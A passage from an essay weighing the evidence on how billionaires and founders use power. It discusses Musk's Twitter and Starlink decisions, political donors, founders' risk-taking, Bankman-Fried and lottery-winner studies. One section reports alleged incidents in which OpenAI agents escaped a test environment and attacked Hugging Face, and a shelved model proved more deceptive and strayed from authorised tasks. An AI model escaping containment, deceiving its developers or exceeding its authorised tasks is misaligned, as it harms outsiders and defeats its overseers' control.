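Both studies defined the rich as people around the 90th percentile of income, who are much less rich than billionaires. They also counted each proposal equally, so losing on a minor issue could cancel out winning on a trillion dollars in tax. The very rich might get their way on much more than 53 percent of what they care about, or they might win mostly when people around the 90th percentile agree with them.

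### Buying Twitter

Musk bought the social network Twitter, which he later renamed X, for $44 billion in October 2022. He had tried to back out, and he completed the purchase after the company sued him. The price was about 90 times what he spent on the 2026 midterms, but owning the company let him decide who was allowed to speak on the network and how it ranked their posts, which no campaign donation could have done. Within a month he asked users to vote on whether to reinstate Donald Trump, whom the previous managers had banned, and then reinstated him.

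Musk also seems to have used Twitter to increase his own audience. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that after a post by President Joe Biden about the Super Bowl drew far more views than Musk's, engineers worked through the night and changed the ranking system to boost Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. If that account is right, he made himself more prominent just by giving his staff an order.

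#### Did X change what people saw?

Outsiders have found it harder to establish whether X favoured Musk's politics. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) compared engagement with posts by Musk and by other prominent political accounts. Around July 13, 2024, views of Musk's posts rose by about 138 percent and reposts by about 238 percent, much more than for the other accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones.

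That was the day a gunman shot at Trump, and Musk endorsed him. X may have changed its ranking system, but people also had a new reason to look for Musk's posts. Graham and Andrejevic had no access to the system itself, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

An experiment gives stronger evidence about ranking in general. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users of X to either its ranked feed or a chronological one, and compared their opinions after seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. They were also about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, but their party allegiance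 didn't measurably change.

Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The ranked feed promoted conservative activists, and people who started following them kept doing so after they switched it off. Some of the effect of an owner's choices could therefore last after he no longer owns the platform, because users still follow the accounts it promoted.

But the experiment compared X's ranking with no ranking, not with the ranking Twitter used before Musk bought it. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) found that, under the previous owners, ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries. Some of the tilt may therefore predate Musk, perhaps because conservative posts drew more reactions. A fair test of his effect would have required the same experiment before and after the sale.

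The purchase gave Musk control over the rules and probably a larger audience. There is decent evidence that the ranking under his ownership moved some opinions, but nobody has shown that it changed an election result.

Owners of older media have similar powers. In October 2024, Jeff Bezos stopped the Washington Post, which he owns, from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. More than 200,000 readers cancelled their subscriptions. The endorsement probably wouldn't have changed many votes, and Bezos said he wanted to restore readers' trust in the paper's independence. Still, his decision was enough to block it, and the people who objected could only leave.

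### Starlink in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help, and about ten hours later Musk announced that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was active there. Ukraine's army soon depended on it to communicate and fly drones. Musk's quick response supports people who admire billionaires for acting when governments are slow. No government had a comparable network ready, and Musk could offer his without winning a vote.

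The same freedom let Musk decide where Ukraine could use Starlink in combat. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with naval drones that relied on Starlink. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

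Musk disputed this, and Isaacson corrected his account. Musk said Starlink had never been active around Crimea and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war and in escalating the conflict. He later added that US sanctions prevented the company from providing service there without government permission, and that he would have activated it if the president had ordered him to.

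The two versions differ on whether Musk interrupted a service or refused to extend it, but in both the attack failed because he chose not to supply a connection. His fear that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons was a serious one, and American officials shared it that autumn. If sanctions were the real obstacle, he was also partly following public policy. Yet he described the decision mainly as his own judgement about the risk of a wider war, a judgement people usually expect governments to make.

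Reuters (2025) reported a more serious incident in *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia*. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least 100 terminals lost service. Soldiers lost contact, drones stopped working, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav stalled, though Ukraine later took the town. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate without saying which parts, and pointed to a company statement that Starlink was committed to serving Ukraine. Musk wrote in March 2025 that he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals, however much he disagreed with its policies.

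These episodes are the clearest case of a private person directly deciding a public matter. A political donor depends on voters responding, and the owner of a social network can't make its users agree with him. By Musk's own account, he only had to decline a request over Crimea. The Ukrainians had no other network they could switch to in time and no way to appeal his decision.

Governments later regained some influence. The US Defense Department signed a contract with SpaceX in 2023 to pay for Starlink service in Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to block unregistered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using the network without permission. Ukraine benefited a great deal, but the block still required SpaceX's agreement.

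Starlink is limited evidence about billionaires in general, because very few of them own anything like it. Someone with a property fortune can't stop an army by turning off a service. But an owner of the most capable AI systems might be able to, if hospitals, companies and armies came to rely on those systems as Ukraine relied on Starlink.

### Billionaires in office

Some billionaires go into politics themselves. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts studied more than 2,000 billionaires around the world for *Billionaire Politicians* (2023) and found that over 11 percent had held or sought political office, usually an influential one. Those who ran in elections won most of the time, and they tended to be on the political right.

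That is a very high rate for any group, and it probably reflects both a desire for power and an unusual ability to get it. But billionaires entered politics much more often in autocracies than in democracies. Where courts are weak and a ruler can seize a company, rich people may take seats in the legislature to protect their property, and the ruler may offer them seats to keep them loyal. So the 11 percent can't all be people who wanted to run a country.

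Money does not guarantee victory either. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and won only in American Samoa. Ramaswamy, himself a billionaire, lost in Ohio despite support from Yass and Musk. Billionaire candidates have a good record overall, but that may partly be because most of them run only when they expect to win.

Musk instead gained influence through a government post. After he spent heavily on the 2024 elections, Trump chose him to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose task was to cut federal spending. He held the post from January to May 2025 as a temporary government employee. DOGE staff gained access to agencies' computer systems, and the administration dismissed tens of thousands of federal workers and dismantled USAID, the main American foreign aid agency.

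Closing a government agency takes official authority, which capability alone does not provide. Musk's money helped him get the job, but the legal authority to close an agency came from the state, and as a private citizen he could not have dismissed its staff. In practice, it was a little unclear how much authority Musk himself held. The White House told a court in February 2025 that he was only an adviser with no authority to make government decisions himself, while Trump publicly described him as being in charge.

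His time at DOGE also shows that one kind of power can quickly turn into another, and that the result can depend on a single relationship. Musk fell out with Trump as he left DOGE, but the two later reconciled, and Trump gave him the National Medal of Science in October 2026. After the midterms, Democrats promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to Trump once they take control of Congress in January, so a lost election could hurt him beyond the money he spent on it.

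### How many stay out

Musk accounts for so much of this record that one could easily mistake evidence about him for evidence about the whole group. Welch found that 170 billionaire families supplied $1.7 billion of federal political spending between January 2025 and late August 2026. Fifteen of them gave 57 percent of it, and the other 155 gave a little under $5 million each on average.

For comparison, Forbes counted 902 billionaires in the United States in 2025. One family can include several billionaires, so the two figures don't give an exact share, but most American billionaires probably weren't among Welch's donors. Those missing from the list may still have spent money on politics, because Welch also found nearly $600 million from sources that don't disclose their donors, and the total leaves out lobbying and state campaigns such as California's. Brunet (2026) found in *Big Changes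 to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* that the top 40 midterm donors now give more and disclose less than they did when the Supreme Court lifted the limits.

The very richest are more likely to take part in politics, since most of the 100 richest Americans whom Page, Seawright and Lacombe studied gave money to it. But even the families in Welch's count had spent only about 0.04 percent of their combined wealth on politics. The Forbes 400 give roughly 0.5 percent of their wealth to charity each year, about twelve times that share, and the yearly gap is larger because Welch's figure covers more than one year.

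The donors don't all want the same thing either. Welch classed 113 of the families as giving mainly to Republicans and 45 as giving mainly to Democrats, with the rest roughly balanced. George Soros and his family were among the few Democratic donors in the top 15. Spending by people like Soros and Musk partly offsets, so the rich as a group have less power than their total spending suggests.

It is hard to know why some billionaires stay out of politics. Some may not want to influence anybody. Others may be content with existing policy, or think that a donation would annoy their customers and achieve little. A billionaire who gives nothing because he expects to lose is poor evidence of what he would do if he were sure of winning.

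## Whether founders take greater risks, and with whose lives and money

Self-made millionaires say they are more willing to take risks than other people, and most founders of venture-backed companies get nothing when the company is sold or closes. But people's willingness to risk their own savings may not predict how much risk they take when someone else bears the losses.

Suppose a fund manager can bet $100 of a client's money at even odds, with a 40 percent chance of winning. He keeps any winnings and the client bears any loss. The bet loses $20 on average, but it earns the manager an average of $40 and can't cost him anything. Even a manager with no taste for risk would take it if he cared too little about the client.

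### Millionaires' appetite for risk

The best evidence on rich people's appetite for risk comes from a long-running German household survey. *The personality traits of self-made and inherited millionaires* (Leckelt, König and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare 1,125 people who had at least €1 million with 23,721 who had less than €800,000. Everyone rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Earlier research had found that these ratings predict fairly well how people bet real money.

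The millionaires rated themselves 0.63 standard deviations higher than the non-millionaires did. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen millionaire would outscore a randomly chosen non-millionaire about two times in three. The table shows average ratings after adjusting for age, sex and education.

| Main source of wealth | Millionaires | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
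| Own business | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Inheritance, gifts or marriage | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Mixed or unclear | 6.6 | 5.1 |

People who had built what wealth they had through a business, but weren't rich, were bolder on average than people who had inherited a fortune. This suggests that people who are already bold start businesses, and a few of them become millionaires. Leckelt and colleagues call their evidence only suggestive, because they measured wealth and personality at the same time. Success in business might also make people bolder, and studies of windfalls can test this more directly.

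The millionaires were about as agreeable (friendly and compassionate) as everyone else once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. People rated themselves, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the rich take risks because they care less about who gets hurt. Leckelt and colleagues worry instead that a bold person in an important position may choose plans that are too risky for the more cautious people who have to live with the results.

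Only 61 of these millionaires had €10 million or more, and the richest had €131 million, less than a tenth of the median billionaire's fortune. Among the self-made millionaires, richer people were more willing to take risks. Billionaires may therefore be even more willing, but the survey can't confirm this.

### The odds that founders accept

Founders' choices are also evidence of how willing they are to take risks. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) studied American founders backed by venture capital, which is money investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. Founders received an average of $5.8 million when their company went public or was sold, but almost three quarters received nothing.

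In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) updated this work with data on about 180,000 founders between 1987 and 2021. They found that 84 percent received nothing. In 74 percent of cases, the company failed or its investors took all the proceeds. When there was money for the founders, each founder had a 38 percent chance of having left before the payout. The top 2 percent of founders received 80 percent of the total value.

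The average payoff was still large, equivalent to about $460,000 a year after tax. But Azevedo and colleagues calculate that a moderately cautious person, who would dislike halving her wealth as much as she would enjoy doubling it, should give up no more than $60,000 a year in salary for a chance at it. People who give up more may like risk, overestimate their own chances or enjoy running a company.

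The founder's own losses are also limited. She may spend years on a below-market salary, but outside investors, including pension funds, put up most of the money. These investors know that most young companies fail, so they spread their money across many of them. An ordinary start-up failure therefore mostly hurts people who agreed to take the risk.

#### Rule-breaking in youth

Some founders may also be unusually willing to harm others or break rules. *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) uses a survey that has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were aged 15 to 22. In 1980 the participants answered 20 questions on topics including shoplifting, damaging property, assault, drug use and trouble with the police. Decades later, Levine and Rubinstein compared the answers of participants who had become employees with those of participants who had started incorporated businesses,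 which they treat as a sign of serious entrepreneurship.

The business owners had scored 0.2 standard deviations higher than employees for rule-breaking as youths. They were also twice as likely to say they had taken something by force. The link between rule-breaking and starting a company was strongest among people who had done well on an aptitude test.

However, the effect is small. In Levine and Rubinstein's example, a person at the 75th percentile for aptitude who broke the rules slightly more than average had 6.6 percent higher odds of becoming the owner of an incorporated business than an average person. If the average person's chance were 5 percent, this person's would be about 5.3 percent. The typical incorporated business in the survey had two employees in its owner's first year, so few of these owners resembled a technology billionaire.

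After accounting for other traits, Levine and Rubinstein also found no strong link between young people's answers about rule-breaking and their later answers to a question about a risky sale. Many of the acts the young people admitted to had victims, whereas the sale would have risked only their own money. A founder's boldness as an investor may therefore be weak evidence of whether she would put other people in danger.

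### Seeing only the winners

*Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a gamble or a trait only by the people it worked out for. It can make reckless bets look wise, because the people who lost them don't become famous.

Suppose 100,000 people start with $1 million each. Each stakes everything on a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the money and a 49 percent chance of losing it all, and anyone who wins bets everything again, for up to ten rounds. Every round multiplies the group's expected wealth by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so ten rounds multiply it by 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But the chance of winning all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 percent. Around 119 people end up with just over $1 billion each, and everyone else has nothing.

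The 119 billionaires would tell an interviewer that boldness pays, although they had no more skill than the people who went broke. If the game continues to 20 rounds, expected wealth rises to almost 50% above the starting amount, but a player's chance of having any money left falls to about one in 700,000.

A careful player facing the same odds would stake 2 percent of her money each time, which would make it grow fastest in the long run and leave her very unlikely to go broke. But even if she won all ten bets, she would be only 22 percent richer, so she would never appear in a study of billionaires.

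Many founders are skilled, but to the extent that luck matters, a billionaire's success is poor evidence that his bets were sensible. Bold people will also be more common among billionaires than among everyone who tried to become one, even if boldness ruined most of those who had it. A person who has won all his large bets may also be the least likely to expect to lose the next one.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's bets

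The odds in that example come from a question the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in January 2022. Cowen asked whether he would take a bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of everything disappearing, and whether he would keep taking it (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022).

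Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two Earths wouldn't interfere with each other, and wondered how anybody could know the odds were real. He then accepted the hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would surely end in nothing, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Bankman-Fried had a moral argument for his risk-taking. A second billion dollars adds much less to one person's happiness than the first, so it makes sense to be cautious with money you plan to spend on yourself. But if you plan to give the money to strangers, the second billion may help almost as many people as the first. He planned to give away most of his fortune, and he felt strongly that a person trying to maximise everyone's welfare should be neutral about risk and care only about the average result.

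So generosity can be a reason to gamble more. This is a problem for optimists about people made powerful by AI, because a ruler who wished everybody well could still follow this argument until he lost a bet that nobody could undo. The argument also depends on knowing the odds precisely, because if the true chance of winning were 49 percent instead of 51, each round would shrink the expected result by 2 percent.

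FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers had deposited money there to trade, but about $8 billion of it had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, which used it for investments, loan repayments and other spending. The customers had not agreed to this risk. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

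The people winding up FTX later recovered enough to offer most customers at least the dollar value their accounts had when the exchange collapsed. The judge refused to treat this as a reason for leniency. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and uses the winnings to pay back his victims.

Bankman-Fried's views on risk help explain why he bet so much, but to commit his crime he also had to be willing to deceive people. Someone can want to make enormous bets and still be honest about whose money is at stake, and plenty of bold founders never touch their customers' deposits. The courts could punish Bankman-Fried and recover some of the money because only a company had failed. If he had lost Cowen's bet, nobody would have been left to do either.

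### AI leaders who warn of catastrophe

Several leaders of AI companies are building technology that they have publicly said could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of it going well. Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with an estimate of 10 or 20 percent for the chance that AI ends humanity, but he thought the likely benefits outweighed that danger. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he co-founded OpenAI that December.

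These figures are personal guesses, and they aren't directly comparable. A future that goes "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive.

Anthropic warned investors more formally in a November 2026 filing for its planned sale of shares that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Shareholders can ordinarily lose no more than they put in, so the public would bear any losses beyond what insurers and the company could pay.

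#### The defence that others would be worse

The usual defence is that somebody will build the technology anyway. In a 2015 email to Musk, later disclosed in litigation, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to those who care less about it.

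If this is right, Amodei's 25 percent doesn't measure the risk he is imposing, which depends on how much his company changes the odds. Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer, whose own chance would be 20 percent, joins the race and is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk falls to 25 percent, so joining was the responsible choice.

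But suppose the extra competitor makes both companies hurry, adding 8 percentage points to each one's risk. The total becomes 33 percent, and the careful developer has made things worse. So the defence depends on how much an additional company speeds up the race, and its founder has an obvious interest in underestimating that. Careless companies can use the same defence, since each founder can believe that the others are worse.

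#### The lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They used warnings by the companies' leaders as evidence that those leaders know about the danger. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits reject the argument that someone will build the technology anyway, and say that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

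Their complaint also describes harm that has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a separate case, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

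Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment, so the incident is better evidence about risks to outsiders than anything a chief executive said about the end of the world. But no court has yet ruled on the allegations in either complaint, and the nonprofits chose the most alarming quotations they could find. Using executives' warnings against them could also discourage others from speaking about danger.

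### Appetite or competition

The same companies have sometimes held back. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment.

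Giving up a product launch in such a competitive business is evidence of restraint, but it is limited because a deceptive model would also have annoyed customers and invited more lawsuits, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, a leader who simply enjoyed danger would probably have released the first model.

Some leaders say they would go slower if their rivals did too. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies publicly agreed to slow down together. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the users argue that the alleged deal breaks competition law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies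 asking the government for regulation. The companies also face a separate lawsuit for refusing to stop.

This supports the view that competition drives much of the risk. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors without making the world much safer, and coordinating with competitors to slow down may be illegal. Google's behaviour also supports this view. Its founders handed the chief executive's job to a hired manager in 2015, yet it has still raced to build more powerful models. If founders' personalities were the main cause, Google should have been noticeably more cautious.

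Competition explains less about why these people entered the race. Altman chose to start an AI company months after he called the technology a threat to humanity's existence. Musk had warned about AI for almost a decade before he founded xAI in 2023. He also can't easily blame shareholder pressure now, because SpaceX's shareholders can't dismiss him. Neither man is necessarily reckless in general. Musk, for example, cited the danger of nuclear war when he refused Ukraine a Starlink connection near Crimea. But both decided that a risk to everyone was worth taking, and most of the people exposed to it had no say in the decision.

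The people who thought the risk too great mostly didn't start AI companies, so today's leaders are more likely to be people who found it acceptable. Suppose 20 people could each start the race, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of judging that the benefits justify the danger. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 88 percent, even though the typical person in the group would refuse. Once someone starts, the others have a new reason to join, so a few people's unusual tolerance for risk can create competition that more cautious people feel they have to respond to.

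If founders take risks mainly because of competition, a person made powerful by AI who had no rivals could take the time to check whether a plan was safe, as Herd would expect. If founders take risks mainly because they are confident in their own bets, having no rivals would remove the pressure to hurry, but it would also remove the people best placed to stop a bad bet.

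## Whether wealth changes people or reveals them

If great wealth corrupts people, giving powerful AI only to kind and honest people won't keep anybody safe for long, because they may not stay kind and honest. If wealth mostly lets people act on wishes they already had, choosing carefully who gets powerful AI could do much more good. The best evidence comes from lottery winners, who turn against taxes on wealth, but researchers have found no clear change in their moral values or in how often they commit crimes. Most of their prizes were far below a million dollars, though, and the money gave them no authority over anyone.

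Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent of candidates for great power would abuse it, and that a screening process rejects four in five of those while passing everyone else. Only about 1 percent of the people who pass would abuse their power. But if power also corrupts a tenth of the decent people, about 11 percent of those who pass end up abusing it, compared with 14.5 percent without screening. Screening still helps, but proportionally much less than it would if power corrupted no one.

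### Why a random prize is informative

Comparing rich people with everyone else can't show what money does to a person, because the two groups probably differed before the rich got rich. The gap between them combines the effect of wealth with selection:

observed gap = (rich people as they are − the same people without their money) + (those people without their money − everyone else)

Suppose rich people average 60 on a scale of selfishness and everyone else averages 50. If the rich would have averaged 57 without their money, wealth added 3 points and selection accounts for the other 7. But nobody can observe how the rich would have scored without their money.

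A lottery avoids this problem because chance decides which players become richer. Winners and losers would have had about the same average score without the prize, so the money caused any later gap between them.

Lottery winners can be fairly compared only with people who had the same chance of winning. Someone who buys 50 tickets a week wins more often than someone who buys one, and probably differs in other ways too. For one Swedish lottery, *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) therefore matched each big winner with non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month. For another, it compared people who had all won a place on a television show, where a scratch card decided whether they took home $7,000 or $700,000.

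### What winning does to people's politics

*Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Doherty, Gerber and Green, 2006) reports interviews with 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern US state between 1983 and 2000. People who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views on inequality and social insurance hardly differed. The results for three of four general questions about inequality pointed in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the economics website Econlib.

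Brännlund and colleagues confirmed most of this with a larger sample. In 2016 they surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draws. The players' prizes totaled $277 million. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, so it gave winners no reason to think about their luck while answering. The table shows how much each $100,000 in prize money changed their answers, in standard deviations, with the 95 percent confidence interval implied by the published standard errors.

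| Attitude | Change per $100,000 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | +0.044 | +0.013 to +0.075 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | −0.032 to +0.030 |
| Placing oneself on the political right | +0.022 | −0.007 to +0.051 |
| Belief that success comes from hard work | −0.028 | −0.063 to +0.007 |
| Tolerance of morally dubious behaviour | +0.005 | −0.024 to +0.034 |

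Only the change in views on capital taxes is clearly different from zero, and it is small. It would move the median Swede to about the 52nd percentile. The last row tests a theory that people who receive a windfall buy things they used to disapprove of, then relax their morals to match. The winners showed no sign of this.

The winners' change of mind about taxes looks like simple self-interest. They turned against taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, while their views on taxing income from capital didn't measurably change. If Sweden brought back its old wealth tax, a $100,000 winner would owe up to $803 a year. Winners earn a little more from investments and a little less from work, but the resulting changes in their income taxes nearly cancel out. The effect on their views seemed to fade as they spent the money, although that trend could be due to chance.

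Winners seem to have changed their minds about a particular tax but not about what people owe one another. A billionaire who fights a wealth tax, as Sergey Brin did in California, may likewise be reacting to what he would have to pay, without any change in his character.

Cohn and colleagues found that self-made rich people accept more inequality than people born into wealth, and the lottery winners offer some evidence about why. Winning didn't strengthen their belief in hard work and may have slightly weakened it. So the self-made probably either held such views before they got rich or acquired them by earning the money. Lottery studies can't distinguish between these explanations, because winners don't earn their money.

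#### Do winners move to the right?

Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, reported a bigger change in Britain. They used a survey that questioned the same people every year. Among those who hadn't favoured the Conservative party the year before, about 13 percent of people with no lottery win switched to the Conservatives, compared with nearly 18 percent of the 354 who had won more than £500.

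The survey didn't record how many tickets people bought, so some of the bigger winners may have been heavier gamblers. Following the same people over time reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. It is also hard to see why £500 would change anyone's interests enough to change their party. The largest win was about £185,000, but the average was only £223. Brännlund and colleagues point out that the British effects are orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary differences between richer and poorer people.

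The Swedish evidence on parties is weaker but points the same way. In *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (2023), an earlier version of their study, Brännlund and colleagues found that $100,000 raised support for four right-of-centre parties by 1.7 percentage points. But they hadn't planned this test in advance, and when they also counted the nationalist Sweden Democrats as right-wing, the increase fell to 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

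Winning the lottery didn't create political ambition either. Among more than 400,000 Swedish players, about 2.1 percent became candidates for office, and winning $100,000 changed that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It had no detectable effect on voting. *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) found that a win shortly before an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 points, but that is only a small part of the turnout gap between rich and poor people. Billionaires seek office much more often than these players did, so the reason is probably either something about them or an effect that only a very large fortune has.

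### Whether money changes how often people break the law

Crime is a better test of conduct than a questionnaire. Winners should commit fewer crimes if need and fear make people behave badly, as Herd argues, and more if money corrupts.

*Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) matched about 280,000 Swedish lottery players to records of criminal convictions. The average conviction rate over the seven years after a draw was 3.8 percent. Each $100,000 won raised that rate by an estimated 0.19 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.11 points to a rise of 0.48.

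Cesarini and colleagues also studied prison records for almost 1.2 million American lottery winners. The data don't include ticket purchases, so they compared winners of large and small prizes, then subtracted the same difference among people who would not win until eight years later. They estimated that each $100,000 won raised the chance of imprisonment by 0.04 percentage points from a base of about 1.2 percent, which is again indistinguishable from no effect.

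The police didn't suspect the Swedish winners of significantly more crimes either, so the winners don't seem to have committed more crimes and avoided conviction by hiring better lawyers. One result does suggest that wealth corrupts people. When Cesarini and colleagues left out prizes above about $595,000, winners had small but statistically significant increases in convictions and fines. They had planned this check in advance, but they ran many tests, and a few will usually come out significant by chance.

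The lack of a clear effect is striking because poor people go to prison so much more often than rich people. American men in the bottom tenth by income are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence over five years as men in the top tenth. Even in Sweden the ratio is 20. An earlier version of the study (2023), based on Swedish data alone, ruled out an effect of money on crime as large as a fifth of the gap between richer and poorer people. Most of that gap must therefore come from other differences, such as upbringing or temperament.

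This result counts against the view that comfort alone makes people behave better, and mildly against the fear that money turns decent people into criminals. The winners faced the same police and courts as before, which makes the comparison fair but also limits it. Someone who wanted to commit fraud but feared prison had roughly the same reason to hold back after winning.

### The claim that richer people behave worse

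A much more famous set of studies seems to show that wealth and bad behaviour go together. Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, reported seven of them:

- At a busy junction, drivers of expensive-looking cars were more likely to cut off other drivers.
- At a pedestrian crossing, close to half the drivers of the most expensive-looking cars failed to stop for a waiting pedestrian. All the drivers of the cheapest-looking ones stopped.
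- Upper-class people were more likely to say they would act unethically in imagined situations.
- People whom the researchers had led to feel high in status took more sweets from a jar meant for children.
- Upper-class people playing an employer were more likely to hide from an applicant that the job would soon disappear.
- In a dice game that participants scored themselves, upper-class people were more likely to exaggerate their totals to win a prize.
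- Upper-class people approved more of unethical behaviour at work, though lower-class people approved about as much after the researchers asked them to think about the benefits of greed.

Only the experiment with the sweets tried to change how rich participants felt, so only it directly tests an effect of status. The other results could reflect selection. Cars are an especially poor measure of wealth because people choose them. Lönnqvist, Ilmarinen and Leikas (2020) surveyed Finnish car owners and found that disagreeable men were more likely to drive high-status cars, so some aggressive drivers of these cars may have been aggressive before they could afford them.

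The results have not held up well either. *Social status and unethical behavior* (Jung and colleagues, 2023) repeated both driving studies with larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, lists three attempts to replicate *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. Two failed and one, by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017), had mixed results. That study pooled its data with the original data and found no support for the idea that the effect of class depends on attitudes to greed.

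The original results were also suspiciously consistent. If an effect is real and each study has a 60 percent chance of detecting it, the chance that all seven detect it is 0.6⁷, or about 3 percent. An unbroken run of successes from small samples can mean that some failures went unreported or that the researchers had some freedom in how they analysed the data.

Large surveys give mixed evidence on whether people of higher social class behave better or worse than others. *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behavior* (Trautmann, van de Kuilen and Zeckhauser, 2013) used a representative Dutch sample and found no consistent difference in either direction. People's behaviour depended on the act and on what they had to gain or lose. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) found that people of higher class were more likely to donate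 and volunteer, and were more generous to strangers in an economic game.

*Social Class and Prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025) combined 471 studies with more than two million participants and found that people of higher class were slightly more helpful. The correlation was about 0.07, which means class explains only about half of 1 percent of the differences in how helpful people were. The link was stronger when others could see what people did, so some of it may be concern for reputation.

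Some evidence still supports Piff and colleagues. Coughenour and colleagues (2020) watched drivers at crossings in Las Vegas and found that those in more expensive cars were less likely to stop for pedestrians. But the general claim that richer people are less ethical now looks wrong, or at least far too broad. Few billionaires took part in any of these studies, so the pattern could be different at the very top.

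### What rich people do with money they could keep

The field experiment in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment* (2021) avoids some of these problems because the participants didn't know they were in one. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop delivered envelopes to the wrong addresses in rich and poor neighbourhoods of a Dutch city. Residents could see that each envelope held either cash or a bank-transfer card that was worthless to anyone but the intended recipient. Returning an envelope took a little effort and earned no reward.

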